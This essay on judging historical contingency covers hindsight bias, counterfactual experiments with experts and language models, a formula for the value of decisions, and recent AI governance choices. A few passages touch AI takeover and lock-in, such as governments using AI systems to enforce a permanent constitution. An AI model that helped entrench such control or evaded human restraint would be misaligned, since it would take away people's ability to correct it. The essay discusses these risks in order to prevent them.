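Hindsight also affects more than one kind of judgment. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes between misremembering one's own forecasts, feeling that an outcome was foreseeable, and feeling that it was inevitable. People can have one without the others. A historian who admits that nobody saw an event coming may still believe that it was bound to happen, and only this second belief is about whether the event could have been avoided.

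### Scenarios that threaten a theory

Theories, like hindsight, can distort how experts judge the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how experts react to "close calls", scenarios in which a small change would have led to a very different outcome. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain many particular events, such as the rule that states unite against any country that threatens to dominate them. Experts who trusted such a law and preferred simple, final explanations tended to reject close calls that contradicted it.

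They had three ways of doing so, which correspond to the three questions. Suppose someone believes that other states would always have stopped Hitler, and then hears that Germany could have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept bombing British airfields. This person can argue that German commanders would never have kept to that plan, so the decision could not have differed; that Britain would have held out even if they had, so the outcome would not have differed; or that a German victory would only have delayed Germany's defeat until the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war, so the difference would not have lasted.

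Rejecting a scenario for these reasons can be reasonable. If a theory has explained many other cases well, a story that contradicts it deserves some suspicion. But experts go wrong when they apply stricter standards to scenarios they dislike. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often argued that the forecasts had almost come true. An expert who sees close calls when they excuse a failed forecast, but never when they count against a favourite theory, is probably defending beliefs rather than weighing evidence.

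As in process tracing, the safeguard is to decide what would count as evidence before looking for it. Someone who thinks German commanders had no real choice about their targets could agree in advance that drafted orders for continued attacks on airfields would count against this view. Historians can also ask whether they would accept the same argument about a scenario that supported their theory.

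### Curves for the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow also tested how the wording of a question changes judgments of contingency. They asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis, which began for Kennedy on 16 October 1962, when he learned of the Soviet missiles, and eased on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove them. For each day, the experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending was, which produced an "inevitability curve" that reached 100 per cent when they thought peace had become certain. They also estimated how likely all of the more violent endings were, which produced an "impossibility curve" that reached zero when they thought violence could no longer happen.

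The crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, so the two probabilities for any day should add up to 1. When Tetlock and Lebow compared groups that had answered in different ways, the sum averaged 1.19. Among open-minded experts who had broken the violent endings into parts, it reached 1.38. An expert could seem to believe that both endings were likely. Tetlock and Lebow found a similar pattern when they asked experts how Europe came to dominate the world.

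People who ask only why something happened underestimate how easily it could have gone otherwise, because they look for causes that pushed towards the actual outcome. They find plenty, and have no reason to look for causes that pushed the other way. Carr advised working out why history had to go as it did, advice that Tetlock has described as "almost a prescription for hindsight bias".

Listing alternatives has the opposite effect. Someone might give "a violent ending" a 20 per cent chance, and then give 10 per cent each to fighting confined to Cuba, a conventional war in Europe, a limited nuclear exchange and an all-out nuclear war. The total is now 40 per cent, although the four endings together cover no more than "a violent ending" did. Each ending becomes easier to imagine once it has a name and some details, and people are reluctant to give something they can imagine a chance of only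 2 or 3 per cent.

Open-mindedness reduces hindsight bias but can make people overrate the chance that things would have gone differently. Tetlock, borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calls experts with one big idea hedgehogs and those who draw on many ideas foxes. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book on forecasting, Collins notes that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to actual outcomes than they had, and that foxes did this less. But foxes are also good at imagining alternatives, and a long list of vivid ones can lead them to overestimate how likely those alternatives were. The most open-minded colleague may therefore not give a historian the most balanced judgment.

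### Using the curves

Historians can use this weakness to check their own estimates. They should first define the outcome and its alternatives so that exactly one of them must happen. One group then estimates the chance of the actual outcome at several dates, using only what was true or already under way at each date. Another group, which has not seen these figures, estimates the chance of the alternatives. A historian working alone can do the two tasks some weeks apart.

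Subtracting the second estimate from 100 per cent gives another estimate of how likely the actual outcome was, usually a lower one. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much the wording of the question matters. The table applies this to the victory of TCP/IP, using invented estimates.

| Date | Chance that TCP/IP becomes dominant | Chance of any other result | Sum | Range for TCP/IP |
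|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 35% | 85% | 120% | 15–35% |
| 1984 | 55% | 65% | 120% | 35–55% |
| 1988 | 75% | 60% | 135% | 40–75% |
| 1991 | 95% | 10% | 105% | 90–95% |

Between 1977 and 1984, both groups' estimates move 20 points towards TCP/IP, so the change probably does not come from the question each group was asked. Between 1984 and 1988, the estimates of the historians explaining TCP/IP's success rise another 20 points, but those of the historians listing alternatives rise only 5. More research would help most on these years, for example on how seriously companies were considering DECnet. By 1991 the two groups nearly agree.

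If the historians break the alternatives into parts, they should do the same for the actual outcome. The missile crisis could have ended peacefully through a public deal over American missiles in Turkey, a secret deal, or a Soviet retreat under the blockade. The added detail then inflates both estimates, and dividing each by their sum brings the total back to 1. When the sum is 1.19 or 1.38, this division is only a convention, since nobody knows which estimate was further off, so historians should report the range as well. Agreement between the curves does not prove that either is right, because both groups know what happened and may share the same hindsight bias.

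### Recognising important events at the time

People who live through an event see it without hindsight, but they may not know that it matters. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything that was happening could not tell which events historians would later consider important, because an event's importance depends on what happens after it.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested this argument on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them for the department's official record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could have picked out these cables at the time. They scored each cable by how its senders had labelled it, such as secret, urgent or for the president's attention. They also trained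 a machine-learning program on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and tested it on those from 1979.

| Method, tested on 1979 | Cables it picked | Picked cables that historians later chose | Chosen cables it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning program | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Historians chose about 1 in 1,900 of all the cables from 1979, compared with about 1 in 45 of those picked by the diplomats' labels and about 1 in 7 of those picked by the program. Danto was therefore wrong if he meant that later importance is entirely unpredictable. But both methods missed most of the cables that historians chose. The program gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in the 1970s but now looks like part of the history of gay rights.

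The program may have done better than the table suggests. Of its 173 apparent mistakes, 83 were cables on the same subjects as cables that historians chose, and the historians would not have wanted every cable about one negotiation.

The study measures how important events were, not whether they could have gone otherwise. The State Department's historians knew what happened after 1979, so their choices may reflect some hindsight. Even so, the results undermine confidence in spotting a critical juncture while it is under way. Diplomats' labels produced far more false alarms than correct picks, and the quiet events they overlooked were much harder to find.

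### Scoring historians against real evidence

Weather forecasters improve partly because they soon find out whether it rained. Historians never find out what would have happened without Asilomar, so they can repeat the same mistake for a whole career. But they can test themselves on facts they do not yet know.

Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, propose that historians predict what closed archives contain (*Predicting the Past*, 2025). Britain, for example, withholds many government documents for twenty years, and historians often know which files exist but not what is in them. *Predicting the Past* suggests adding such predictions to articles, registering them before visiting an archive, or checking the guesses in older books against documents released since. It also suggests tournaments where many historians predict the contents of documents that only the organisers have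 seen. Gill and colleagues have no results yet, and it is unknown whether foxes would beat hedgehogs at predicting the past as they do at predicting the future.

A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A historian who gives an 80 per cent chance that a file contains a draft of the rules scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

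This method is useful for judging whether a decision could have differed, because the answer often depends on drafts, private doubts and discarded plans. Bernstein and Bundy, for instance, could have estimated the chance that Soviet archives would show Stalin seriously considering foreign inspection. The method is less useful for judging consequences, because no archive can show what would have happened if Stalin had accepted inspection.

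Natural experiments can fill part of that gap. In the imagined case of 40 towns voting on face recognition, 8 of the 20 towns that narrowly rejected a ban had one anyway five years later. Historians who had seen only the towns where the ban passed could estimate how likely each town would have been to have a ban five years later if the vote had failed. If their estimates averaged 80 per cent, they would be seriously underestimating how much the votes mattered, since the true figure should be close to 40 per cent. This would test the estimates as a group against real events, but it could not show which estimate for a single town was right.

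### Worlds that researchers can rerun

Simulations allow a much more direct test, because researchers can save a simulated world, change one thing and run it again to see what happens. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, did this in a programme called FOCUS, in which hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that the lessons analysts draw from a failure often depend on claims about what would have worked instead. IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but gives no figures for how much it helped.

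*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes a related project in which teams of three answered 18 "what if" questions about one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and a model of street traffic. Participants had an hour of training on the simulation and three hours of training on a method of analysis. Over six days they studied similar past cases, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it with their team and revised it.

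Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the team members' answers. Including each person's initial forecast along with the revised one reduced the error by 0.0066 compared with a simple unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the simulation's actual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, but if the last result held up in larger studies, it would suggest that people's accuracy about actual outcomes is a poor guide to how well they judge what would have happened otherwise.

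Other researchers have used simulations to test the methods of social science. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which DARPA (formerly ARPA) had teams study four simulated societies whose causal workings were hidden from them. The researchers concluded that big data does not serve policy without context.

Lustick and Tetlock, in *The simulation manifesto* (2021), want to use simulations to study real countries as well as to train forecasters. Their main example is a model of Bangladesh from the summer of 2013, meant to help the US government shape its policy there. The model represents many individuals and groups following simple rules. Running it many times produces a range of possible futures or pasts, so analysts can see whether the actual course of events was typical. *Reaction*, a published commentary, replies that modellers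 already do this under the name "exploratory modelling", and raises the problem of validation, or how to check that such a model resembles the country.

The main difficulty with simulations is validating them. If a programmer writes a rule that makes states unite against the strongest, would-be conquerors will fail in most reruns. That result follows from the rule and doesn't show whether Hitler was bound to fail. Reruns also vary only what the programmer allows to vary, so a model that leaves out accidents and illnesses will make history look more settled than one that includes them.

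People who do well in a simulated world have shown they can follow a chain of causes, adjust to a changed condition and avoid claiming too much certainty. These skills should help with real history, but they don't replace knowing what Stalin wanted or how the NIH worked. A high score in a strategy game is therefore very little reason to trust a historian's claims about 1946.

### Language models

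Testing language models is cheaper than testing people because models can answer thousands of questions about simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. The models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen over the next 210 turns. Nine of the models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313. Their combined average rose from 0.205 for the nearest turn to 0.264 for the furthest, which is slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent. Most of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

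To test counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game and changed one civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 extra gold. They report that telling the models about the change brought a small gain for all nine. In a further check, they gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a "what if" statement that changed nothing, and its Brier score (lower is better) barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the statement concerned the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, so the model clearly responded to the content of the change, but not necessarily well. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations rather than a full study.

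They also suggest running each world many times with different random events and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. This would measure contingency directly, because an outcome that occurs in 95 of 100 reruns is close to settled, while one that occurs in 50 is open.

Across 30 models, scores on forecasting questions about the game Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world forecasting questions, which is some evidence that the skill carries over. But both sets of questions were about what would happen, not what would have happened if something had been changed. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike real politicians.

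Language models also have severe hindsight bias. A model that has read thousands of explanations of why the Baruch Plan failed can hardly estimate the plan's chances as if it were still June 1946. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, tests models on 1,907 questions about past events and lets them research each one using only web pages saved before the answer was known. This works for recent events that are not in a model's training data, but not for events in 1946.

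A more radical solution is to train a model only on old texts. In late 2025, a group led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained on texts from before cutoff dates such as 1913 and 1946. Historians could use the 1913 model to estimate how likely a European war was, and compare the result with their own estimates. If the historians' estimates were much higher, hindsight might be the reason.

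This comparison can mislead because misdated texts and later editions may let knowledge of the future into the training data, and a small model may give a poor answer because its reasoning is weak. Even a perfect model would reproduce what writers expected, which can differ greatly from what was likely. For example, a model trained on everything published by July 1945 would contain no information about the American bomb or the spies who had told Stalin about it.

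## From past contingency to the value of acting now

Whether anyone should work on an upcoming decision depends on how much good the decision could do, how long the good would last, how much of it would happen anyway, and whether the people considering the work could affect the result. A historian may correctly judge that a similar past decision could have gone otherwise without answering these questions.

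### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for the value that a decision adds:

value added = significance × persistence × contingency

The total value added by a decision to adopt a safety rule, Δ*V*, is the product of the rule's persistence, contingency and significance. Persistence is *T*, the number of years the rule lasts. Contingency is Δ*T*/*T*, where Δ*T* is the number of those years in which the rule would not have been in force without the decision. Significance is Δ*V*/Δ*T*, the average good the rule does per extra year.

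Suppose a rule prevents 20 serious accidents a year and lasts 40 years, but the government would have adopted it 10 years later anyway. The decision to adopt it early added 10 of the 40 years, so its contingency is 0.25 and its value is 20 × 40 × 0.25, or 200 accidents prevented. Crediting the decision with all the accidents the rule prevented would give 800.

This assumes that the rule ends on the same date whenever it starts, perhaps because the technology becomes obsolete. If a later rule would also have lasted 40 years, the decision only made the 40 years start earlier. Δ*T* is then zero and significance is undefined. A second version in the same paper avoids the problem by defining contingency as the share of the rule's value, rather than of its duration, that depends on the decision.

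Contingency in this formula measures how much the outcome depended on the decision, not whether the decision itself could have gone otherwise. The American declaration of war in 1941 was almost certain, but its contingency could be close to 1 if the United States would have stayed out of the fighting without it.

Close referendums suggest realistic values for policies. Voters in American states have narrowly passed or rejected hundreds of policies since 1900. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that failed. So about half of the passed policies still in force after a century would not have been in force if voters had rejected them.

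### The chance of changing the decision

People can estimate the value of their own work by multiplying the value of the decision by how much they raise the chance that it goes the right way. If a campaign has a 50 per cent chance of winning without an organisation's help and a 51 per cent chance with it, the organisation adds one percentage point, even if the campaign wins.

The table compares a widely contested law with an obscure technical standard, using invented figures.

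| | National licensing law | Technical testing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented each year | 500 | 20 |
| Years in force | 20 | 40 |
| Contingency | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Accidents prevented because of the decision | 8,000 | 200 |
| Percentage points a small team adds | 0.01 | 5 |
| Accidents the team prevents on average | 0.8 | 10 |

The decision on the law is worth 40 times as much, but thousands of people are already trying to influence it, while only a handful attend the standards committee. The team therefore achieves about twelve times as much by working on the standard. If a rare skill let the team add 0.2 points to the law's chances, the law would be the better choice.

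MacAskill and colleagues show that the effect of crowding depends on how progress grows with the work done. If it grows logarithmically, the 11th person to join a project adds about 95 times as much as the 1,001st, but if it grows in proportion to the work, both add the same amount. Obscurity is therefore only a rough sign of an opportunity, and some decisions are obscure because they matter little.

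### Open decisions that most people cannot change

Some decisions could have gone otherwise because they depended on chance. Cohen and Li (2026), in *The Micro-Geography of Persuasion*, found that conversations between US senators affect how they vote, and that senators mostly talk to those who sit nearby. They estimate that random seating would have reversed the outcomes of 59 consequential bills over 30 years. But a campaigner who knew this would still not have known which senators to reseat, or been able to reseat them.

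Other contingent decisions depend on a few insiders. If Turner is right that about a dozen people were free to decide Germany's future in January 1933, most other Germans could have done very little that month. Matthew Meselson could show Henry Kissinger his studies of biological weapons because they had been colleagues. A stranger with the same arguments might have had no effect.

Opposing efforts can also cancel out. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and each spends $10 million. An extra $1 million raises one side's chance from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If the other side matches it, the chance returns to 50 per cent and neither side gains from the extra spending, even though the decision could have gone either way throughout.

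Even someone who changes the outcome of a decision may gain less than it seems, because the losers can try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied American towns that voted on preserving open land between 1988 and 2012. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Towns that narrowly rejected their first measure later passed 0.28 more measures on average than towns that narrowly approved theirs, so the net effect of a narrow win was about 0.72 extra measures.

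Conversely, people can sometimes do useful work on an outcome that is bound to happen by bringing it forward. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, imagines two equally good changes that others will make anyway, one after the other. Someone who can make only one of them today should choose the second, because it would otherwise come later.

Even when a rule is certain to pass, its details may still be open. If the accident rule is certain to pass this year, campaigning for it achieves nothing. But adding a clearer definition that prevents two more accidents a year for 40 years, with a contingency of 0.9, is worth 72 prevented accidents (2 × 40 × 0.9). The NIH would probably have written rules for recombinant DNA without the Asilomar meeting, but Sydney Brenner influenced what those rules required by arguing for the use of weakened organisms.

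### Waiting for a policy window

One strategy is to save effort for the rare moments when it can change the most. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, a short period when officials are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is ready, and political conditions favour it. Bills rarely pass in their first year, and their supporters often reintroduce them until a window opens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies the idea to AI and warns that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

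The strategy requires people to recognise a window. Suppose work during a real window achieves 15 times as much as the same work at other times. If only one apparent window in ten is real, work during an apparent window still achieves more on average, but only 2.4 times as much (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1). The false alarms in American diplomats' labels suggest that even one in ten may be optimistic.

A window is also of little use to people who have nothing ready. The National Science Foundation could require TCP/IP in 1985 because working software existed, and the NIH committee could use a long report from an Asilomar working group as its template. If a window has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will open in the next decade. A proposal drafted now would be ready for it, even if the window closed too quickly for anyone who started drafting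 after it opened.

Two recent proposals for AI policy emphasise this kind of preparation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the main aim for now is to help people identify, study and debate risks, rather than to get every substantive rule right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises governments for ranking risks by likelihood when experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. It proposes instead that governments rate each of their capabilities against a wide range of scenarios to decide which to strengthen. Much preparation may go unused, so it works best when the same draft or skill would help in many different crises.

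The best time to act also depends on who is acting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Fewer people will have worked on the risks by the earliest date, but later dates leave more time to gather money and understanding. The note tentatively concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers trying to prevent an AI takeover can do the most good in the earlier scenarios, while funders can do more if automation comes later.

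### Collingridge's dilemma and reversible choices

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and society depend on it, and it is very hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects often become evident only through the spread and use that make control difficult. Most of the experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade, and some comments described the resulting gaps in Collingridge's terms.

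Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Suppose a proposed rule has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it stays in force for 40 years whatever happens, its average value is 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 400, or 80. If a review after five years always repeals a harmful rule and keeps a good one, the average rises to 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 50, or 220. Reviews can reach the wrong result, and opponents may use them to attack a good rule. But in this example the review is worth having unless it would repeal a good rule more than two-thirds of the time.

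In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes a similar case for preserving governments' ability to restrain AI. Barnett lists 15 ways of losing that ability and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Because nobody may recognise the point of no return, Barnett recommends acting early and considers the downsides relatively small. The size of those downsides matters to the argument because keeping one option open can close others, as when a government restricts research today so that it could enforce a wider halt later.

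International commitments could be reversible too. According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), MacAskill suggests that countries make more of their commitments explicitly temporary while they do not know which permanent ones would be best. He warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that such proposals are not deeply vetted. A temporary commitment may also do less good while it lasts, since people invest less in complying with a rule they expect to end.

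### Whether some effects could be permanent

If a decision's effects could last for thousands of years, their duration would largely determine the value of acting now. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that some decisions this century may have such effects. Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors had different values, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove these limits. A dominant government might, for example, build an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them.

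MacAskill adds that power need not be permanent at first. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage is twice as long as the last and has a 90 per cent chance of success, the government has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If every stage lasted 10 years, the chance of surviving that long would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on whether each success makes the next stage longer.

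In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that long-run effects should decide most choices, partly because most effects fade. The United States bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam heavily, yet half a century later the most and least damaged areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some apparently lasting effects, such as lower trust in the African regions hit hardest by the slave trade, but other scholars dispute many of these findings.

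The bombed cities are weaker evidence about policy, because the reasons for living there remained after the bombing. A rejected law may have nothing similar to bring it back, and the American referendums show that a narrow vote can matter for a century. But a century is very short compared with the periods MacAskill has in mind. He can reply that history before advanced AI is a poor guide to what will be possible after it, but his case then depends on predictions about technology that nobody has built.

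Thorstad also argues that people usually cannot tell whether a long-run effect will be good or bad. Rome's destruction of Carthage clearly changed history, but even now it is hard to say whether for the better. One formula he cites shows how to allow for unreliable forecasts. If people start with no reason to expect good rather than harm, they should multiply a forecast of an action's value by

*D* = 1 ÷ (1 + *σ*²ₑ/*σ*²ᵤ)

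where *σ*²ₑ is the variance of the forecasting errors and *σ*²ᵤ is the variance of the true values. If the errors vary nine times as much as the values, *D* is 0.1, and a forecast of 1,000 units of good should count as 100.

Thorstad accepts that long-run effects may sometimes justify a decision. One example is a survey funded by the US Congress, which since the 1990s has mapped about 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Human extinction looks like a special case because most people would agree that it would be permanent and bad. MacAskill answers that it is less special than it looks, because anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover is already judging that a future run by people would be better than one run by AI.

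This is a fair reply, but some such judgments are much safer than others. It is easier to be confident that a permanent dictatorship would be bad than to know which constitution should last for ten thousand years. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the case for preventing permanent mistakes less than it weakens the case for choosing a permanent arrangement now.

### Averaging over uncertainty

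People are often unsure how contingent an outcome is, and averaging over the possibilities can give a very different estimate from using only the most likely one. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the accident rule would have arrived two years later anyway, and a 30 per cent chance that it would never have arrived, which we count as a 40-year delay. On average the decision adds 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40, or 13.4 years, compared with two years if we consider only the most likely outcome.

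| Judgment | Extra years of the rule | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to "inevitable, only two years later" | 2 | 40 |
| Averaged | 13.4 | 268 |
| Rounded to "open" | 40 | 800 |

Rounding to "inevitable" would lead someone to wrongly prefer another project certain to prevent 100 accidents, while rounding to "open" would lead them to wrongly reject one certain to prevent 500.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that averaging the contingency percentages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a rule is equally likely to last 10 years, all of them because of the decision, or 90 years, only 9 of them because of it. The contingencies are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55, and the average duration is 50 years. Multiplying these averages gives 27.5 extra years, but the true average of 10 and 9 is 9.5. Working out the extra years in each case before averaging them is safer.

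The same calculation should include the chance of influencing the decision, which may be lowest where the decision matters most, since a rule that would otherwise never pass may have powerful opponents. Suppose a team could add 5 percentage points to the accident rule's chances if the rule would have arrived two years later anyway, but only half a point if it would never have arrived. The team's work would then add an expected 0.7 × 2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 40 × 0.005 = 0.13 years of the rule, preventing about 2.6 accidents. Multiplying the average influence by the average number of extra years would give 9.8 accidents, nearly four times too many.

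## Which decisions in AI governance were open, and which are open now

Recent decisions about AI are useful evidence of how open the next ones will be. The drafts and public statements from these decisions are easy to find, but most of the effects are less than three years old, so any answer to the third question is provisional.

### California's veto

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

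Newsom could easily have signed the AI bill he vetoed. Both houses had passed it by wide margins, and AI companies were divided over it. In practice the decision was his alone, because although California's legislators can override a veto, they have not done so since around 1980.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This suggests that the objection did not decide the veto. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement, so those duties probably troubled him more than the threshold did. He may also have changed his mind. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill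 for over-breadth* (2024) reports that he announced further work on AI risks along with the veto, and the experts he appointed recommended more transparency in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

How much the veto changed depends on which part of the bill one looks at.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Planned start | What happened after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans | 2025 | California required this from 2026 |
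| Hire outside auditors every year | 2026 | Illinois will require this from 2028 |
| Be able to shut a model down | 2025 | SB 53 left this out |

The veto delayed published safety plans by about a year and audits by about two. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These delays assume that SB 1047 would have survived. Its opponents could have asked for amendments before the audits began, or pressed Congress harder to override state laws on AI. The Senate rejected an attempt to do that by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, but a stricter Californian law might have given it more support.

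### Similar laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois now have similar AI laws, but the history of New York's law, the RAISE Act, shows that much of the similarity comes from copying. That makes the similarity weaker evidence that some such law was bound to come.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53. In December Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a version that replaced the original text almost word for word with California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill without these changes. Legislators accepted most of the new text but kept several of their own provisions. One will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared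 with 15 days in California.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that the New York and California laws now both define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The two legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen the number 50 independently.

The final New York law is therefore very weak evidence of what states would do on their own. The original RAISE Act, passed in June, is better evidence, but it too had a Californian precursor, SB 1047. Both bills required a "safety and security protocol" and defined a "critical harm". Illinois acted last and could draw on both states' laws.

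Without California's SB 53, Governor Hochul would have had to sign the legislature's text, veto it or write her own. SB 53 gave her a milder text that a large state had already accepted. It probably made a New York law both more likely and weaker. The two laws now act as backups for each other, because they cover much the same few companies. If California repealed its law, New York's would still require those companies to publish safety plans.

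### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Parliament added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties.

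Negotiators reached a compromise in December after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model also has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

The decision on the EU's AI Act was open enough that France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block it. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three had about 47 per cent. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, but any doubters may have given in by then.

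Without the compromise, the large developers might have behaved much the same for a while, since sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. But that promise carried no penalty, while the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A later attempt at binding rules would also have faced worse conditions, because the EU's leaders became much more worried about falling behind economically after the European elections of June 2024. December 2023 is therefore a fairly good candidate for a critical juncture in the regulation of these models.

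The rest of the Act has proved less durable. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due a year later. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The American government's purchasing rule for OSI had a similar weakness, since it required products that barely existed.

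### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also slow down without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). He says no incident prompted the delay.

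The decision was open, because no law or emergency forced it. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the decision delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can go on improving training methods, with help from the models they already have. A simple calculation gives a feel for the size of the effect. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late costs 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. (The 6 per cent is invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed.)

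Waiting periods affect research more directly. Amodei proposes a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland's median estimates assume that companies repeat the wait with each new model:

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
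|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results roughly agree with Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because Gould and Bostock used the same group's model.

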